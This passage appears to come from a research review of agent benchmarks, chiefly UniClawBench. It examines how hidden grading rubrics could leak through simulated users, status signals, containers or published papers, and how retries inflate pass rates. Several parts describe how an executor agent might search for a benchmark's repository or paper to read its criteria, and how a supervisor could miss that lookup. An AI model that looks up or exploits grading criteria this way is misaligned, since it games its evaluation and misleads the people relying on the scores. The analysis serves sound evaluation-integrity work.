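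Gong and colleagues didn't follow the rule in their main experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user and judged the conversations, and it was also one of the 17 models under test, along with another Gemini model. They acknowledge that the same model served as user and judge, and they regraded fewer than 50 of the conversations with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to estimate the effect.

DeepSeek's scores were lower on average, but not for every model. On empathy, it scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 lower than Gemini had by 61 points out of 100, but scored the two Gemini models higher by 10 and 31 points. The empathy scores therefore show no sign that Gemini, as judge, favoured Gemini models. Gong and colleagues describe the change of judge as a general shift that preserves the ranking, which is hard to reconcile with such uneven differences. With only about four conversations per model and setting, the check is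 weak evidence either way.

Using different model families is still a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for grading and never testing it, but warns that overlapping training data could preserve some of the bias. A panel of judges is another option. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five families, accuracy was the same or better, and self-preference fell but didn't disappear.

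### A judge that creates the test

UniClawBench's supervisor can grade only what the executor happened to do and save. The judge in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes part in the test instead. The agents are characters in a simulated household, and the judge plays a family member. To find out whether a character keeps promises, the judge might ask for a cup of coffee and watch whether the character fetches one.

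Ryu and colleagues compared the participating judge with two judges that only read the records of ordinary sessions. All three used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the same rules for the final verdict. The participating judge found enough evidence to decide 92% of the criteria, against 56% and 54% for the others. It agreed with human labels 70% of the time, against 33% and 40%. Much of the difference came from situations that rarely arise unprompted, such as insults and broken promises.

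The participating judge still identified only 60% of the failures that people had labelled, compared with 82% of the passes. It did worst on memory, where agreement with people was 33%, because the evidence was spread over a long history. UniClawBench's supervisor could have similar trouble with long transcripts.

A judge that talks to the agent can also give away the answer. Ryu and colleagues use another model to screen each message before the judge sends it. For example, if the test is whether a parent will stop a child from doing something dangerous, the judge is allowed to say that the child is reaching for a knife. It is not allowed to tell the child to stop, because the test is whether the parent will do that.

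If a UniClawBench supervisor could ask questions, it might resolve its doubt about a hotel price by requesting the missing screenshot. But its questions would be based on the rubric, so they could reveal the rubric's contents to the executor. Asking questions would probably also help less than in the household, since the client's request already requires the executor to do most of what the rubric checks.

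### Letting a program calculate the score

A simpler way to resolve the confusion over the 0.65 would be to have the supervisor report what it found for each checkpoint and have a program apply the weights and caps. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) uses a similar method for a business-analysis agent. A model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response reaches a conclusion or contradicts itself, and fixed rules turn the answers into a score.

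Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each graded the same 259 responses in two ways. In one, the models answered questions and rules turned the answers into a score. In the other, the models gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation, which here measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves, was 0.86 with questions and rules and 0.81 with overall scores. The gap was larger when the models classified whole sessions by how smoothly they had gone. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 when rules derived the outcome and 0.63 when the models chose it directly.

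Both comparisons measure whether two Claude models agree. Ren and Ahn point out that agreement doesn't make the models correct, and they plan to collect human judgments. The comparisons also favor the method, because Ren and Ahn dropped any question on which the two models agreed too little.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents RULERS, a system that fixes the scoring procedure in advance and ties each score to evidence in the text. Its scores agreed with human scores more closely than those of other methods in most of the settings tested, and they changed less when the researchers reworded or reordered the criteria. The tests covered written texts, so they don't show how well the approach would work on an agent's files and tool calls.

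A program that did UniClawBench's arithmetic would show whether the supervisor had applied the 0.40 cap, but not whether it had read enough of the evidence. Ren and Ahn ran into this second problem. To save money, they first gave their graders only the beginning and end of long answers, which for the longest reports came to about 6% of the text. These excerpts made 18 of 20 such reports seem free of contradictions, but when the graders read all 20 in full, only one was.

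## How the grading criteria are kept from the agent

The rubric is a fair test only if the executor doesn't know what it contains. In the Library of Congress task, for example, an executor that leaves out evidence about the major traps can score at most 0.75. If it learned this halfway through, it would add the evidence, and its final score would be a less accurate measure of how it works for a client who gives no such hints. The executor can't open the rubric, so the most likely source of a hint is the simulated user, which sends the executor a message after each unsuccessful round.

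### What reaches the simulated user

Chen and colleagues kept the rubric out of the simulated user's workspace, so the simulated user cannot reveal it, even if it makes a mistake or the executor persuades it to help. This is safer than giving the simulated user the rubric with instructions not to repeat it.

The simulated user's prompt also forbids it to mention supervisors, scoring, hidden references or the number of turns left, and tells it to work out the most likely public reason why the task is unfinished. These rules probably do more for realism than for secrecy, since a client who mentioned a score would reveal that the job was a test.

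The simulated user does receive the status signal, which Chen and colleagues describe in their main text as limited and high-level, such as whether the attempt has passed, failed or can still be repaired. But the four fields listed in their appendix include the numerical score, and a score such as 0.65 is much more precise than a label such as "recoverable".

The paper lists seven fields in the supervisor's decision. Four are passed to the simulated user and three are withheld: the reasons, a list of missing files, and a set of guidance tags. The supervisor's prompt also asks for an eighth field, its confidence in the verdict, but the paper doesn't list it as either passed on or withheld.

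The prompt's wording also suggests that someone outside might read two of the withheld fields. The supervisor must list only missing files that are safe to mention publicly, and choose tags that match public guidance for the next step. But the prompt describes the reasons as strictly internal. Perhaps an earlier version of the benchmark sent the list and the tags to the simulated user, and nobody updated the prompt.

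The supervisor's signal presumably arrives in the file `supervisor_feedback.json`. The simulated user's workspace has two more files about the state of the conversation, `turn_state.json` and `role_history.jsonl`, but Chen and colleagues don't describe their contents. If the history file included the supervisor's full output, the simulated user could read the supervisor's reasons despite the four-field limit.

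Rewriting is the last step in keeping the grading criteria from the executor. The simulated user returns a draft message, a tone (neutral, firm or urgent), a mode (silent, nudge or instruction) and a list of key points, and the rewriter turns these into the text that the executor reads. Chen and colleagues published the finished message from the Library of Congress run but not the draft or the rewriter's rules, so their paper doesn't show whether the rewriter changed anything.

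Fixed rules can remove words like "supervisor" and "rubric", but they are much less likely to catch a criterion phrased in ordinary language. For example, any client might write "Please explain why you rejected each of the other records", but that sentence could also come straight from a checkpoint. Most of the protection therefore has to come from limiting the information given to the simulated user.

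### How much the status signal can carry

Information theory puts an upper limit on how much of the rubric can leak through the signal. Let $R$ be the rubric, $S$ the status signal and $F$ the follow-up message. Let $V$ be everything the simulated user can see apart from the signal, including the public task, the trajectory and the saved files. If the simulated user learns about $R$ only through $S$, then

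$$I(R;F \mid V) \;\le\; I(R;S \mid V) \;\le\; H(S \mid V)$$

The term on the left measures how much the message reveals about the rubric to someone who has already seen the visible work. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first inequality holds because the simulated user can't pass on more information about the rubric than it received. The second holds because the signal can't carry more information about the rubric than it carries in total.

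To find the limit, count the different signals that the simulated user might receive. The runner calls it only when the verdict is *continue*, so the verdict adds nothing. The recoverable field shouldn't add anything either, because *continue* is for work that the executor can still repair. That leaves three possible states (in progress, incomplete, or complete but wrong) and the score. If scores have two decimal places, there are 101 of them, and

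$$H(S \mid V) \;\le\; \log_2(3 \times 101) \;\approx\; 8.2 \text{ bits}$$

A run with two follow-ups can therefore leak at most about 16.5 bits this way. 8.2 bits is enough to pick one message from a list of about 300, but far too little to spell out a rubric of several hundred words.

The real amount is probably smaller, because the simulated user has read the work and can already guess roughly how good it is. If it could narrow the possibilities to one state and five likely scores, the signal would add at most 2.3 bits. But the supervisor's output format doesn't limit the number of decimal places. The two published scores have two each, and every extra digit would raise the limit by 3.3 bits. The three-level confidence field would add up to 1.6 bits if the simulated user received it too.

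Even a few bits could be useful to someone who knew how to interpret them, since identifying one of the nine caps in the Library of Congress rubric takes only 3.2 bits. Six of those caps are general, and other tasks may use them too. If they do, a score of exactly 0.85 would suggest that only minor files or details are missing. The simulated user has no list of caps, so it shouldn't be able to make this inference. A future model might, because its training data could include the paper by Chen and colleagues, which lists the caps in its appendix.

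Removing the score would lower the limit to 1.6 bits. The simulated user isn't allowed to mention the score, so it would lose little except a guide to how firm to be.

The limit applies to averages, so an unusual signal can reveal more than 8.2 bits in a particular case. It also covers only information about the rubric that isn't already visible. A message that points out a mistake in the executor's own files can help the executor a great deal, but it counts as zero bits. Any follow-up also reveals that the work isn't finished, and the limit excludes the value of learning this. If the supervisor's reasons reach the simulated user by some other route, the limit doesn't apply.

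### The supervisor's reasons and the client's complaint

The Library of Congress run gives some cause to wonder about that last possibility. The simulated user's message closely resembles the reasons it was not supposed to see:

| Supervisor's private reasons | Simulated user's message |
|---|---|
| The executor fetched only the first page of results and took five records from it in order | Replace anything inferred from just the first page |
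| The exclusions file claims seven items but lists only one | The exclusions file says seven items, but the saved data has one |
| The notes describe record 2006686829 as a rights problem, when it is a "thumbnail / restricted case" | The notes make this mistake, and the record is a "thumbnail / restricted case" |
| The executor asserted that two Trail Creek Ranch records were duplicates but gave no evidence | The reasoning about the two Trail Creek Ranch duplicates looks speculative |
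| One follow-up could get the executor to recheck the official item data and make its files consistent | Recheck the official item data and make the files consistent |

The exclusions, the misdescribed record and the duplicates appear in the same order in both texts, and the phrase about record 2006686829 is identical, including the slash. The supervisor's two guidance tags, one about fixing internal consistency and the other about broadening the pool of candidates, also fit the message.

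Chen and colleagues attribute the specific complaints to the simulated user's own reading of the executor's files. This is plausible because someone who read the files and the run log carefully could have found all of these faults. The calculation above partly supports this explanation, since a signal of 8.2 bits could not have conveyed a record number, the name of a ranch and a miscount. If the four-field limit held, those details must have come from the files.

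It's less clear why the simulated user chose the same faults as the supervisor. If the files contained 20 equally noticeable faults and two independent readers each reported three, they would pick the same three about once in 1,140 tries. But real faults aren't equally noticeable, and the simulated user and supervisor were hardly independent. Both were GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, and two copies of a model that read the same files are likely to report similar faults in similar words. Chen and colleagues also chose this run as an illustration, perhaps because the feedback was so apt.

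The remaining explanation is that the supervisor's reasons did reach the simulated user. The simulated user's prompt hints at this, because it suggests that the simulated user can write most messages from the public task, the transcript and the supervisor's feedback file, without looking at screenshots. A feedback file with only a verdict, two labels and a score would help it very little in writing them.

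Another hint is that the supervisor and the simulated user may have made the same mistake. Both wrote that only one exclusion was listed, but when the executor reopened its exclusions file in round two, it reported seven entries, all written by hand. If the executor was right, the shared error is better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer would be. This too may have an innocent explanation, because the supervisor's workspace includes a summary of the visible evidence, which could have misled them both if the simulated user had the same summary.

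The shared model seems the most likely explanation for most of the resemblance, because it doesn't require a fault in the runner. But one run isn't enough to confirm this.

Since the benchmark's code is public, the quickest check would be to run a task and look at what the feedback and history files contain. Researchers could also freeze the simulated user's workspace at the end of round one and generate the follow-up many times under different conditions:

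- **Plant a false complaint.** Add an invented fault to the supervisor's reasons and leave the four permitted fields unchanged. If the simulated user repeats the fault, the reasons are getting through.
- **Remove the signal.** Tell the simulated user only that the work isn't finished. If it still raises the same faults, the visible files are enough to explain them.
- **Change the model.** Use a simulated user from another company. If it raises different faults from the same files, the resemblance depended on using GPT-5.4 in both roles.

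None of this would require another run of the executor, so it would be cheap to repeat on many tasks.

Even if the reasons did leak, the message revealed little about the criteria. The public task already included instructions not to take the first five results, to watch for duplicates and to save a list of exclusions. The message would have shown the executor which visible faults had lowered its score. A real client might have complained about the layout of the notes instead. Some of the improvement from 0.65 to 0.96 might then be due to feedback that matched the grading criteria unusually closely.

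### Simulated users who know the secret

Other researchers give the simulated user the hidden information and try to control what it says. Zeng, Das and colleagues did this in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), where they trained an assistant to work with a user on mathematics, coding and writing. Their simulated user answers questions and gives feedback using reference information for each task, but on mathematics problems it must never reveal the reference answer.

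This rule prevents the most obvious leak, but a user with the answer can reveal a lot without stating it. If the user objects to one proposed solution and accepts another, this shows the assistant which was right. A remark such as "check the second case again" might reveal even more. No limit like the 8.2-bit one applies, because the user has the whole answer and can write anything.

An assistant can also learn to predict how such a user will react. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs to draft a response, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft before showing it. It solved 79.6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for an assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning. This ability is useful in an assistant meant to understand its users, but it would introduce error into an evaluation if the agent had trained with the same simulated user, because part of its score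 could reflect familiarity with that user.

VagueBench, introduced in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models ask for missing information, and its rules are much tighter. In one example, the user writes only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant recommendation for a business dinner near University Avenue, at about $120 per person, preferably with a private room.

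The simulated user has a table that lists, for each of these hidden details, the kind of question that unlocks it and the reply to use. The user reveals a detail only when a question matches it, and only once. If a question matches several details, the user reveals them all. If it matches none, the user picks a stock reply such as "you decide for me". Zhang and colleagues also keep the randomness of the model's output low and log every turn for inspection.

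With these rules, a tester can check in the log whether each revealed detail followed a matching question. A stock reply still leaks some information, because the model can infer that the topic isn't on the hidden list. The simulated user can also misjudge whether a question matches. The larger difficulty for a benchmark like UniClawBench is that a reviewer can't prepare a reply for every mistake an executor might make in a spreadsheet, and replies written in advance from the rubric's checkpoints would reveal the rubric.

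### Checking each message

Another option is to let the simulated user write freely, then screen its messages. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents MemPABench, which tests whether a personal assistant can learn how someone likes to be helped. A user might want short answers at work, or to approve every message before it goes out. The simulated user has access to its preferences but is allowed to reveal them only through its reactions to what the assistant does.

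Li and colleagues use several safeguards. In the prompt, they tell the simulated user not to name a preference or mention the test. The simulated user writes its notes on the assistant's errors and the session's progress in private blocks, and the assistant receives only the block marked as the message. A program then searches the message for leftover labels and test vocabulary such as "target setting". A second model checks whether the message stays on the task and withholds information until the right moment. If a message fails the program's checks, the simulated user must rewrite it, and after three failed retries the session doesn't count.

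They also use UniClawBench's approach for facts about the task. The simulated user receives each fact only at the step when it is allowed to reveal it, so it can't disclose the fact early.

The program's checks rejected 43 messages, and 21,093 reached the assistant. After the experiments, Li and colleagues audited nearly 49,000 sentences from the simulated users' side of the conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 read 1,839 of them: those a filter had flagged as suspicious, a random sample of the others, and some found in further searches. The researchers then reviewed about 300 of those themselves and found no leaks.

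This is good evidence that obvious leaks were rare. It's weaker evidence about subtle ones that the filter might miss, because the random sample contained only 450 sentences. If the true rate of leaks among unflagged sentences were 0.7%, a sample of that size would still contain none about 4% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.007)^{450} \approx 0.04$$

At that rate, the sentences nobody read would contain roughly 300 leaks. The audit isn't evidence that there were that many, but it can't rule out dozens.

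The result also depends on what counts as a leak. In one session, the assistant texted someone without asking, and the user replied that it wanted to approve anything that went to other people. That reply nearly states the preference outright, but Li and colleagues count it as legitimate feedback because the user was reacting to something the assistant had just done. Their definition suits a test of whether assistants learn from reactions, but it would be too lenient for UniClawBench, where a message could restate a checkpoint almost word for word and still be a reaction to the executor's work. An audit would do better to check whether someone with only the public task and the visible files could have written the same message.

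### Banned words and bare scores

*FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that design and check investment strategies. The simulated investor has a hidden strategy, which it reveals only as the agent asks about it. The agent may use market data only up to a certain date, because a strategy tested on later data would benefit from knowledge of the future. The investor tells the agent the date in plain words but never says that anyone will check whether the agent follows the rule. The investor's prompt bans the graders' terms for this rule, "point-in-time" and "cutoff".

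A program checks every dated row the agent delivers, and one late row fails the session. Only 55 of 120 agent sessions passed this check. If the investor had been allowed to use the graders' vocabulary, agents might have recognised the criterion and taken more care than they would for an ordinary client.

Another program screens each of the investor's decisions before the agent sees the message. If it finds internal terms, such as the names of grading files, it requests a new version, up to six times. Two financial experts later read 60 sessions and looked for serious errors by the investor, such as revealing details nobody had asked for. They found serious errors in three sessions, and the most common was leaving while the agent was still working.

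When a session ends, Cao and colleagues send the agent a report on its work. For most aspects of the data and the strategy, the report gives a score but no reason, because the reasons could reveal what the investor wanted. The report resembles UniClawBench's status signal, but it contains many more scores and goes directly to the agent.

The strategy alone has 12 scores, each from 0 to 4, which could in principle reveal up to 27.9 bits of information. The hidden strategy is one of about 3.8 million combinations, not counting the choice of exact parameters, so identifying the combination takes only 21.9 bits. Real reports reveal much less than the maximum because many of the scores measure how well the agent explained or tested its strategy, but the information adds up over repeated attempts.

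Cao and colleagues let an agent with a permanent memory practise each of their ten tasks until it succeeded. It failed every task at the first attempt and needed a median of 34.5 sessions to pass each one. They acknowledge that scores can leak information about the strategy from one attempt to the next, and recommend that leaderboard results come from agents that don't learn between attempts.

The experiment doesn't show how much the scores contributed. The agent could also keep notes on what the investor had told it, and it learned what the graders expected in general, such as a trade log with the price of every transaction. A UniClawBench run allows only two follow-ups, so the executor has far fewer chances to learn this way. The risk would grow if a developer ran the same tasks many times and adjusted the agent after each set of scores.

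Much of the reason for having a simulated reviewer is to test whether an agent understands a specific complaint and acts on it. Minimal feedback, such as "this isn't right yet", would be the simplest way to hide the grading criteria because it reveals almost nothing about them, but it can't test that ability.

### Leaks outside the conversation

The executor might also find hidden information in its own working environment. MemPABench's assistant can access only the files in its working copy of the simulated world. It cannot access the session logs or the notes that the researchers made while building that world.

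UniClawBench's executor has a command line, so hiding the grading criteria from it depends on what the runner puts in the container. The input files, skills and services could contain clues. For example, if a script that plants a trap in the data stayed in the container, the executor could read it and learn where the trap was.

The request to summarise a GitHub repository's activity forbids the executor from using any copy of the data saved in a particular local folder. If such a copy existed, only this instruction would stop the executor from using it, so leaving it out of the container would be safer.

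The open web is a bigger problem, because many of the tasks require a live browser and Chen and colleagues have published their benchmark and code. Other researchers need the rubrics to grade their own runs, so a complete release has to include them. The paper also includes the checkpoints and caps for the Library of Congress task. An executor that found the release or the paper could read the criteria without any help from the simulated user.

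The executor could find the grading criteria fairly easily. Several requests include file paths with the word "clawbench", and the GitHub repository has "clawbench" and "fixture" in its name, so a search for "clawbench" could lead the executor there. Neutral names would remove this clue, but the executor could still search for a distinctive sentence from the request.

The supervisor might not penalise an executor that looked up the test. It may deduct points only for faults that the rubric covers, and a rubric might not mention this one. It could also miss the lookup, because its default copy of a long transcript leaves out the middle. A program that searched the complete transcript for visits to the paper or the repository would be more reliable. Blocking those addresses would also help, though copies can appear elsewhere.

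Models can also learn about a test during training, and then they don't need to search. Li and colleagues measured a version of this problem. They based their four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, so a model that recognised a character might guess the character's preferences without learning them from the conversation. Given a character's name and original profile, models guessed 53.2% of the preferences correctly, against 45.2% expected by chance. After the researchers changed the names and places, the figure fell to 46.4%.

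Changing names would protect a published rubric less, because the task would still be recognisable. Cao and colleagues can easily replace tasks that leak, because a program generates each hidden strategy and the graders check the agent's work against it without a stored answer. They also hide the details of each strategy on their public leaderboard. Chen and colleagues wrote their 400 tasks by hand, so replacing them would take a lot of work. They could keep a small set of new tasks private and compare agents' scores on those with scores on the published ones. If an agent did much better on published tasks of similar difficulty, it had probably seen them or their rubrics.

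## What a chance to retry does to the score

Follow-up messages raise the pass rate even if the rubric stays completely secret. The executor receives one only when the supervisor has found its work wrong or incomplete, so it gets another attempt when it needs one. This helps even if the message contains no advice.

Suppose an executor has a 25% chance of completing a task on each attempt, whatever happened before, and the supervisor never makes a mistake. With two follow-ups, the chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds is

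$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 57.8\%$$

The executor's pass rate more than doubles in this example, even though the executor learns nothing, because the run stops at the first success. If the runner always required three attempts and graded only the last, the pass rate would stay at 25%.

An ordinary client has no supervisor and has to decide when to stop. Suppose the client wrongly accepts half of the failed attempts, as people sometimes do with work they can't easily check. The executor then gets another attempt only if its work is wrong and the client notices, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The share of tasks that end with correct work is

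$$0.25 \times (1 + 0.375 + 0.375^2) \approx 37.9\%$$

A benchmark with a perfect supervisor would therefore overstate what this client gets by about 20 percentage points. In general, if the chance of success is $p$, the client wrongly accepts a share $a$ of failed attempts, and the executor has at most $n$ attempts, the share is

$$p\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big[(1-p)(1-a)\big]^j$$

The supervisor also awards the score, so if it makes these mistakes, they distort the score too. A supervisor that wrongly passed half of the failed attempts would report a pass rate of 94.7%, although only 37.9% of the tasks ended with correct work.

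Researchers ran into this problem before simulated users became common. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined earlier reports that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Some of those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review because the model sometimes made that mistake.

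UniClawBench also ends the run after a pass, so a retry can't turn a pass into a failure. The executor receives a specific complaint before it retries, so some of the improvement may come from what the complaint says, though it is hard to work out how much.

### How real retries differ

The 57.8% depends on every task being equally hard and every attempt being independent. If the executor instead had a 50% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, it would still complete 25% of all tasks on the first attempt, but only 43.8% within three attempts, because retrying never helps with the impossible ones.

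Real tasks vary a lot in difficulty. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) tested agents on 68 office-style tasks. They succeeded in at least one of three trials 66.4% of the time, and in all three 28.9% of the time. If every agent had the same chance of success on every task, the 66.4% would imply a success rate of about 30% per trial, and agents would succeed in all three trials less than 3% of the time. The actual rate was ten times higher, so the successes were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Some of this concentration may come from differences between agents, since the results cover 37 combinations of model and software.

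Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured bare retries in *VRL-Bench*. After each failure, they reset the environment and gave the agent the task again, with no record of what had gone wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 of 640 small web-page tasks at the first attempt. With up to five more attempts at each, it solved 76 of the 157 and left 81 unsolved. If its average success rate of about 75% had applied to every attempt at every task, fewer than one would be expected to remain unsolved.

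A model may also repeat its mistake when it retries. *ContraPrompt* (2026), a method that learns from pairs of failed and successful attempts, kept the temperature, which controls randomness, at 1.0. At lower values, retries tended to reproduce the same failed reasoning in slightly different words.

Testers can measure the effect of independent retries if they run each task many times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, has 20 trials of each of 507 tasks. If an agent succeeds in $C$ of $N$ trials of a task, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed is

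$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. An agent with 5 successes in 20 trials gets 0.60 for $k = 3$. Averaging task by task takes account of differences in difficulty, which a calculation from the overall success rate would miss.

This still describes fresh starts, but UniClawBench's executor keeps its files, so its next attempt may begin from nearly finished work, as it did in the Library of Congress run. That probably makes success more likely than in round one. However, old files can also carry an error forward, and later rounds have only the time that is left.

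### UniClawBench's pass rates

In the July 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate in the OpenClaw framework, at 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 45.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 40.7%. GPT-4.1 had the lowest pass rate, at 15.2%. The type of task made a bigger difference than the model. Opus 4.8 passed 82.5% of the tasks that involve exploring unreliable sources but only 17.5% of those that involve images and other media. Its overall pass rate also depended on the framework, dropping to 38.5% in Nanobot.

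All of these figures count a pass in round three the same as a pass in round one. Opus 4.8 could have reached 47.5% with a first-round pass rate of only 19.3%, even with no useful advice from the simulated user, if its attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. It could also have passed 47.5% in round one and never recovered from a failure. These two agents would be very different to work with. Its lead over GPT-5.4 could likewise come from better first attempts or from recovering from failures more often.

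Chen and colleagues also plot performance by round, and the curve rises consistently. They conclude that feedback from the user over several turns is essential for recovering from errors, but the curve alone isn't enough to show this. In the example with independent attempts, the share of completed tasks also rises, from 25% to 43.8% and then to 57.8%, although nobody advises the executor. If the curve counts passes, it can't fall, because a pass ends the run.

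What is missing is a comparison in which executors get the same extra rounds without the advice. One way to do this would be to copy the container at the end of a failed first round and continue the run under several conditions:

- The executor receives the simulated user's message, as it does now.
- It receives a fixed message, such as "This isn't finished yet. Please keep going."
- It receives nothing. The runner resets the container and sends the original request again.

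The difference in score between the simulated user's message and the fixed one would measure the value of the advice. The difference between the fixed message and the reset would show whether keeping the old files helps. Testers could also send the fixed message after an executor has done the work correctly, to see how often it spoils the result when nobody tells it to stop.

Bai and colleagues use a similar design, in which every method starts from the same first attempt, which removes one source of luck from the comparison. This design would be harder to use in UniClawBench, because copying a container doesn't copy the state of a Slack account or a live website. But many of its tasks use only local files or read public pages, and those would be enough for a useful test.

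The Library of Congress run shows why the fixed message matters. Nobody repeated the run with a bare "keep going", so it is unknown whether the executor would still have rebuilt its script and found the two extra problems, or would only have added a few paragraphs to its notes.

### Experiments with bare retries

The July 2026 benchmark PAIR-Bench includes almost exactly this control. For *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) collected 440 incorrect programs from a programming-contest site and asked models to repair them. A program runs each repair against hidden tests. If the repair fails any of them, another model writes a hint about one group of related failures.

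The hints have six levels. The weakest describes only a symptom, such as an output that is too large. Stronger hints describe the type of input that causes the failure, the information the program fails to track, the faulty part of the code, and the idea needed to correct it. The strongest suggests a specific change but contains no code. If the repair fails, the next hint is one level stronger. If it succeeds, hints for the next group of failures start one level weaker. A model gets up to ten hints for each program.

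For two of their eight models, Le and colleagues also allowed the same number of revisions without any hints:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 53.2% | 35.9% |
| After retries without hints | 78.6% | 57.7% |
| After retries with hints | 95.5% | 90.9% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the improvement isn't merely due to repeated prompting, and the table supports this conclusion. But repeated prompting accounts for 60% of Gemini's total gain and 40% of Qwen's. Readers who saw only the first and last rows would credit the entire gain to feedback.

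These hints come from a model that sees the failing tests and a correct program, so they may be more useful than anything a client could write. In Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, the information is closer to what UniClawBench's simulated user has. In their standard setting, a "teacher" model comments on a "student" model's failed attempt without access to the answer. The control group of students could see their earlier attempts and try again, but received no comments. The table below shows the average improvement between the first attempt and the tenth, in percentage points:

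| Problems | Retries without feedback | Retries with the best teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced roughly half of the improvement, and good comments from a teacher without the answer produced the rest. The estimate for comments may be slightly too high, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results, but it is still encouraging for UniClawBench's design. The largest improvement came at the second attempt, and between 71% and 87% of the total came by the fifth. A limit of two follow-ups therefore probably captures a good part of the benefit of feedback, though these were self-contained problems and not half-hour computer tasks.

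Poor advice can make an agent less likely to succeed when it retries a task. Bai and colleagues tested Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a note about each failure and reads its notes before trying again. Across three models and two benchmarks, the notes worked better than retrying without them in four of the six combinations. On a simulated shopping site, the notes raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%.

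One pair of shopping runs that began with the same failure suggests how this happens. The agent with notes failed all five remaining attempts, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded at once. A mistaken diagnosis can keep an agent repeating the wrong approach, which a fresh attempt may avoid by chance. In Reflexion the agent writes its own notes, but a simulated user who misreads the work and complains confidently could do the same damage.

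In Bai and colleagues' own method, a model divides the remaining attempts between promising corrections and different approaches. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the web-page tasks, the method recovered 118 of the 157 initial failures, compared with 76 for bare retries.

### From no feedback to full test output

García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, varied the amount of feedback in four steps. Their agents write software for small industrial controllers. One task is to switch a pump on when a tank's level falls below 30 and off when it rises above 80, and to switch it off if the sensor stops responding. Seven models attempted five such tasks three times under each condition, for a total of 420 runs. The table adds up the results for all seven models:

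| Feedback | Submissions allowed | Passes out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no testing tools supplied | One | 37 (35%) |
| Only the agent's own tests | One | 39 (37%) |
| Pass or fail after each submission | Repeated | 48 (46%) |
| Detailed results from the hidden tests | Repeated | 56 (53%) |

Moving from the agent's own tests to a pass-or-fail signal added nine passes, but it also gave the agent more submissions, so the effects of the signal and the extra submissions can't be separated. Comparing the last two rows is a better test of the effect of feedback, because both allow repeated submissions within the same hour. In that comparison, detailed results added eight passes.

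That gain came entirely from the weaker models. The Qwen models passed 21 runs with the bare signal and 31 with detailed results, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini each passed one fewer with the detailed results. Perhaps weaker models have to be shown the fault, while a strong model can find it when told only that there is one.

The samples are too small to be sure. Each model had only 15 runs per condition, and García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect a difference between two results only if it was at least about 44 to 49 percentage points. Even across all seven models, the difference between 48 and 56 passes is only about one standard error. The gap between 37 and 56 is more convincing, but all the runs come from the same five tasks.

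*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is much larger. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. It tested 17 combinations of model and software on the whole exam twice, first with a single submission per level and then with a second submission allowed after a failure. Before resubmitting, the agent was told which category of the rubric it had failed.

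The second submission raised the share of completed levels by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 improved from 42.2% to 47.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27.0% to 40.2% and moved from fourth place to second. One configuration fell from 11.3% to 10.0%.

A retry can't turn a pass into a failure, so this decline must have another cause. The two results come from separate runs of the exam, and an agent can do worse in one through random variation. Agents also carry their notes from one task to the next, so a bad lesson from one task could hurt later ones. Random variation and the notes could also affect the gains. The exam's structure probably magnifies the gains, because an agent that recovers at level one also gets to attempt level two.

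The creators say the comparison measures the combined effect of the feedback and the extra submission. A third run, in which the agent learned only that it had failed, would separate the two effects.

Feedback can also change how models rank. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) took three sets of programming problems, shortened each description to one sentence, and had a simulated user help the model over five attempts. The user had the full description and a correct solution, and gave feedback as a sentence, a paragraph, a rewritten question or suggested code. On one set, some of the ten models moved as many as four places from their ranking on the ordinary one-attempt test.

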